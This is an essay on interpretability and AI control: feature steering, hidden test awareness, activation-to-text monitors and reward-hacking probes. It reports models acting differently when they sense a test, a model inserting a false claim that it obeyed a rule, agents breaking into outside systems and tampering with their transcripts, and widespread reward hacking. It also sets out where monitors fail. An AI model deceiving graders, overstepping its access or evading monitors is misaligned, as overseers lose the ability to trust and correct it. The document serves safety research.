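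The obvious way to test a feature in a language model is to turn it up or down, but that shows only what the feature does inside the model. If the feature stands for a pattern in the world, researchers also need an independent way to observe that pattern.

When a model proves a new theorem, people or a proof-checking program can also verify every step without knowing how the model found it, but the proof reveals less about the concepts behind it. Schut and colleagues list three possible sources of superhuman ability: raw computing power, new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge, and knowledge that people don't have. Any of the three could lead to the same readable proof. To tell them apart, researchers would have to study the model's activations while it searched for the proof, and test whether changing a suspected concept affected the search.

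### Which unfamiliar concepts would limit control

Researchers may be unable to name a feature because people have no word for it yet, because it is too complicated to describe briefly, because people can use it but don't understand it, or because it isn't a concept at all. These possibilities have very different consequences for control.

If a concept has no name but people can learn it, it delays control but doesn't limit how much control is eventually possible. Olah's features for telling dogs apart are an example, and the chess concepts probably are too. Once people have learned the concept, they can label examples, build a dial and predict much of what the dial will do. But if an expert needed an hour to learn each concept, learning 10,000 of them would take about five years of full-time work. A safety team would have to choose which ones to study, and might choose badly.

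Concepts too complex to state briefly are a more lasting problem. A model might judge how risky a loan is by combining 200 ordinary facts about the borrower, with different weights and many exceptions. Each fact is familiar, and a computer could reproduce the calculation, but nobody could do it in their head. The label "risky borrower" would fit the typical cases but fail on the exceptions. Text descriptions of activations have the same weakness, since a few short passages can convey the gist and still get the details wrong.

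An operator could turn this feature up or down to change the average decision, but couldn't say in advance which borrowers the change would affect. This limits how precisely people can control the model, even if the feature has a strong effect on its decisions. Software that calculates the effect for each borrower would reduce the problem, provided that people can judge the results.

People can also use a concept without understanding it. A chess player can copy AlphaZero's move without following the plan behind it. The 2023 preprint of the grandmaster study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, reports that strengthening the directions for known concepts improved AlphaZero's play on puzzles. Researchers could test an unknown direction the same way, by checking AlphaZero's moves against the puzzles' solutions. Similarly, the operator in the control-theory example could set a total correctly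 without seeing one of the numbers in it.

That works only when someone can measure the result, as with a chess puzzle that has a solution or a game that has a winner. Suppose a model uses concepts its operators don't understand to propose a plan whose consequences will take ten years to appear. The operators would have no score to guide how they adjust the dial, and they could make the plan look better to them without improving it. Their lack of understanding would limit their control, however well the dial changes the model's output.

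Noise mistaken for a concept doesn't limit control, but it can make control look more limited than it is. An SAE may produce a feature that fires on a meaningless mixture of texts, and many SAE features disappear when researchers retrain the SAE with another seed. Counting all of these as alien concepts would exaggerate how much of the model is beyond human understanding. If a feature is noise, removing it should barely affect the model's output, and studying the texts it fires on shouldn't help anyone predict which new texts it will fire on.

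The teachability test used on AlphaZero is a good way to confirm that a concept is real, because random patterns shouldn't help a student with unseen positions. It is less reliable for ruling concepts out, because a real concept also fails if it is too hard for the student or the student already knows it. The 97.6% of candidates that Schut and colleagues removed could include noise and both kinds of real concept, but only the concepts that were too hard would threaten control. Repeating the test with stronger students would help to find them, since a hard concept, unlike noise, should eventually become teachable.

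## Internal readings and steering on frontier models in use

Developers already use the concepts they can read inside their strongest models, although most of what those models compute remains unexplained. Much of this work concerns evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. People are already familiar with this concept, so the hard part is finding it inside the model and using it.

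### Suppressing test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, its developer learns little from the result about how it will behave elsewhere. Anthropic ran into this problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests unexpectedly dropped to 0%. But the model often recognised the tests. It said so in roughly 13% of automated test transcripts, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic’s Claude Sonnet 4.5 Often Spots Its Own Tests, Raising Evaluation Questions*.

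Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reports the model's safety tests, was the company's first to include methods from mechanistic interpretability. Researchers compared the model's features at different points in training. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that features for "fake or suspicious content" and "rationalism and AI safety" grew stronger. These features also fired on emails designed to tempt the model into blackmail.

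The researchers then steered the model against test awareness. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, they derived the steering directions from SAE features and from pairs of prompts that presented a scenario as either real or fictional. The model then mentioned tests much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more. Nanda and colleagues put the misalignment rate after steering at roughly 8%.

That 8% isn't a reliable estimate of how often the model would misbehave in real use. As with other steering results, it has to be compared with the rate under random pushes of the same length. The chosen direction would account for most of the rise if random pushes produced misbehaviour 1% of the time, but for little of it if they did so 6% of the time.

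Even a large difference between the effects of steering with the feature and steering in random directions could have another explanation. A feature for suspicious content may also make the model wary of shady requests, so suppressing it could remove that caution along with the model's awareness of being tested. But the steering removed only part of that awareness, so the 8% figure could also be too low.

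The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, doubts that test awareness explains most of the model's improvement, because the model's scores also rose in realistic situations where it could not tell it was being tested.

Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, says that simple steering worked better here than more complex methods. This is encouraging on the question of whether control from the inside has a ceiling. Anthropic also suppressed test awareness in its assessment of another model. Test awareness remains a problem, though. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations appear to largely distinguish tests from real use, with only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

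### What Claude Opus 4.6 left unsaid

In the Sonnet case, researchers knew what to look for from what the model had said. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, it used NLAs, which turn activations into text, to look for things the model hadn't said.

An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in other languages. In one case it replied in Russian, and the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian even before the word "vodka", the most obvious cue in the prompt. The model still replied in Russian when the auditors changed "vodka" to "champagne". The auditors examined five such transcripts, each with a different language. The descriptions referred to the eventual language well before the reply began, and rarely to other foreign languages. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected faulty training examples, and later found some that paired a prompt translated into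 English with an answer left in the original language.

This finding is well supported because the training data confirmed it independently of the NLA. It also suggests a way to control a model without steering its activations. The descriptions led the team to bad training data, which a developer can fix directly.

Other findings relied more on judgment. The auditors gave the model a sum whose answer was 491 and rigged its code tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The NLA's descriptions referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the team concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive. An attribution graph confirmed that the model had worked out an answer ending in 91 before it used the tool. The graph supports the team's account of the arithmetic but doesn't establish what the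 model intended.

The team then measured unspoken test awareness. In one test, Opus 4.6 had a chance to blackmail an engineer. It declined without mentioning a test, but an NLA description included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". To count such cases, the researchers took the NLA descriptions for 50 random tokens from the model's replies in each transcript and had a language model judge whether any of them referred to a test. The language model's verdicts matched those of two researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions.

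Nobody can observe directly what the model believed. The researchers therefore checked whether the readings changed as expected when they changed the circumstances.

| What they changed | What they compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tests or real use | 16 evaluations and several kinds of real traffic | Over 5% of transcripts flagged on 10 evaluations, and 4% of Claude Code transcripts |
| Steering towards or away from test awareness | 6 evaluations | Readings rose or fell as expected on all 6 |
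| More realistic prompts | 11 evaluations | Readings equal or lower on all 11, though several differences were within the noise |

The model never mentioned a test on seven of the ten evaluations with rates above 5%. Dubach's *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* gives a rate of 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives a rate below 1% for real Claude.ai conversations.

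That is a large gap, but the 5% line is less certain. It comes from Claude Code, where the method flagged 2 of 50 transcripts. With so small a sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, so an evaluation just above 5% might not differ from ordinary use. Both flagged transcripts were conversations about designing evaluations, which shows that the method can flag a topic when it is meant to detect a belief.

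The steering check is the weakest of the three. The researchers added the steering vector at every layer, including the one the NLA reads, so the NLA may have only described that vector. Rewriting the prompts avoids this problem.

The method also misses cases. On the blackmail test, the model said it suspected a test in more transcripts than the method flagged. Sampling explains part of this gap. If only 1% of tokens carried signs of awareness, a sample of 50 random tokens would miss all of them about 60% of the time. But the descriptions didn't mention a test even right next to where the model said it suspected one. A safety team therefore can't treat the absence of a warning as good evidence that the model is unaware of being tested.

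### Monitors in production

Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-standing aim of fully explaining how models work. A complete explanation had proved difficult, while translating activations into text was proving tractable. The team now prioritises work likely to help with safety immediately or within about 18 months, such as detecting misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

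One reason is that a model's written reasoning is becoming a less complete record of how it reaches its answers. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

During training, an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, was told not to use macros in a task. It used one anyway and added a line to its code stating that it hadn't. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the NLA's descriptions referred to misleading a grader. The model never mentioned this in its output, so a monitor that read only its written reasoning could have missed it.

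Anthropic now runs production monitors built on tools that translate activations into text. Lindsey says these tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. When dangerous conversations are rare, even a fairly accurate monitor would raise mostly false alarms, so a person or another model would have to check what it flags. If one conversation in 10,000 is dangerous, a monitor that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would raise about 111 false alarms for every dangerous conversation it caught.

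NLA descriptions are also long, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues considered it impractical to read every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens, so a monitor of this kind has to choose which parts to read. Developers must also be careful about using the descriptions in training. Dubach worries that rewarding a model for harmless-looking descriptions would teach it to satisfy the reader, which would make the descriptions less useful for audits.

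Probes take much less compute to run. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored. Across three open models and three benchmarks, the rate of reward hacking ranged from 50% to 96% of runs. The probes use a direction in activation space, computed from the difference in average activations on simple, artificial coding examples. They caught some cases that a language model reading the written reasoning had missed.

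Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in good results. It suggests pausing a run when the probe fires, and repairing broken or impossible tasks because they encourage cheating. These suggestions are still informative because neither involves turning the direction down.

Internal monitoring can help only if someone runs it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, searched the 91-page report by METR, an independent evaluation group, and found no mention of activations or interpretability. OpenAI's 51-page report didn't mention them either.

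The outside investigators worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning. The agents had looked for ways to alter these transcripts, and METR found successful small-scale tampering in roughly 7% of those it evaluated. The investigators couldn't query the main model afterwards. As far as the two reports show, nobody had tried to read any features, so a missing feature wasn't the obstacle.

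### Reading a state and setting it

No frontier developer appears to have reported using features to steer a released model in normal use. Golden Gate Claude was a brief demonstration, and Steerling-8B is far from a frontier model. On the strongest models, steering is mainly a testing tool.

Steering a feature can be a useful test of what it does without being a useful way to control the model. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 questions in a two-choice test. When researchers added a sentence suggesting that the user meant harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance. Turning down a single refusal feature brought it back to 93%. This is good evidence that the feature helps the model withhold correct answers, but a developer wouldn't want to turn it down in a released model, because the model would then help people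 who had said they meant harm.

The Sonnet 4.5 experiment also deliberately made the model behave worse. In principle, a developer could do the reverse and steer a released model towards believing that every conversation is a test. Its good behaviour would then depend on a false belief, which might also lead it to treat a real emergency as a test.

Reading a model's internal activations is easier to deploy than steering them because mistakes do less damage. A false alarm wastes someone's time, while a bad steering intervention changes the model's reply, and a permanent one affects every user. A direction can also be useful for reading even if it steers poorly. In "AxBench", linear probes were among the best methods for detecting a concept but among the worst for making the model produce it.

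Developers can also change behaviour with prompts, further training and better data. They may be reluctant to steer released models because these alternatives need fewer resources or have side effects that developers understand better, so their reluctance doesn't prove that steering has reached a limit.

### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

In December 2025, a year before Anthropic's announcement, Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar change. Nanda and colleagues wrote that they had stopped trying to reverse-engineer models completely and were instead working on problems whose solution would directly help advanced AI go well. Near-complete explanations still seemed far out of reach to them, and the useful applications so far had come from very incomplete understanding.

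Their own work on SAEs, which took up much of 2024, was part of the reason. They had judged progress by how well SAEs balanced reconstruction against sparsity. They could improve these scores but couldn't say what a given error meant for anyone trying to use the features. They learned far more from practical tests, including the comparison in which linear probes beat SAEs. SAEs did similarly poorly at helping a model forget things.

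The team now recommends trying simple methods first and starting with a proxy task, a measurable problem where success would be evidence of progress towards the larger goal. Its leading example is steering Sonnet 4.5 to reduce its awareness of being tested. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* supports the approach but raises the question of how researchers would notice that a proxy task had stopped tracking the goal. In the Sonnet 4.5 example, Anthropic's alignment tests were themselves a proxy, and a perfect score turned out to be a sign that they had stopped working.

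Nanda and colleagues concede that they can't rule out the ambitious programme working with more time and investment. In support of continuing it, one commenter on their post argued that nobody can plan the most important discoveries by their expected benefits, and that Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted how their theories would be used. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from smaller steps.

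*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects to how the pragmatic approach selects methods. Interpretability methods have to compete on practical tasks with methods that never look inside the model, so those that score well are kept whether or not they improve anyone's understanding. The paper criticizes NLAs because nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a description, and the description may be false. The Opus 4.6 audit partly answers this objection, because the NLA's descriptions led researchers to training data they could check. But the objection still applies where no such check exists. Proxy tasks also cover only what researchers already know to measure, whereas a fuller account of a model might reveal a problem that nobody had thought to test for.

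Neither company's decision has ended the ambitious work. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* puts the number of full-time researchers on it at 100 to 200, while Shallow Review (2025) estimates 30 to 60 for pragmatic interpretability. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work on neurons. But in the introduction to an interview with Nanda, Wiblin writes that Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead.

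### The missing failures

Readers can't tell from the published cases how often these methods succeed, because companies choose which investigations to describe. A team that publishes explanations of six strange behaviours might have investigated only those six, or forty.

Most of the cases also began with a visible clue. Sonnet 4.5 told its testers that it suspected a test, and Opus 4.6 replied in Russian. Researchers have no reason to look for a behaviour that leaves no clue and for which nobody has found a feature. Nobody can count these behaviours, so successful cases, however many there are, cannot show what share of a model's behaviour the readings cover.

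Companies could at least count the behaviours that are discovered. Lindsey says that Anthropic's team now puts significant effort into investigating real incidents. For every incident, a company could record whether internal readings pointed to a cause that other evidence later confirmed. It could publish the results, including the failures, as researchers already do in experiments with planted behaviours.
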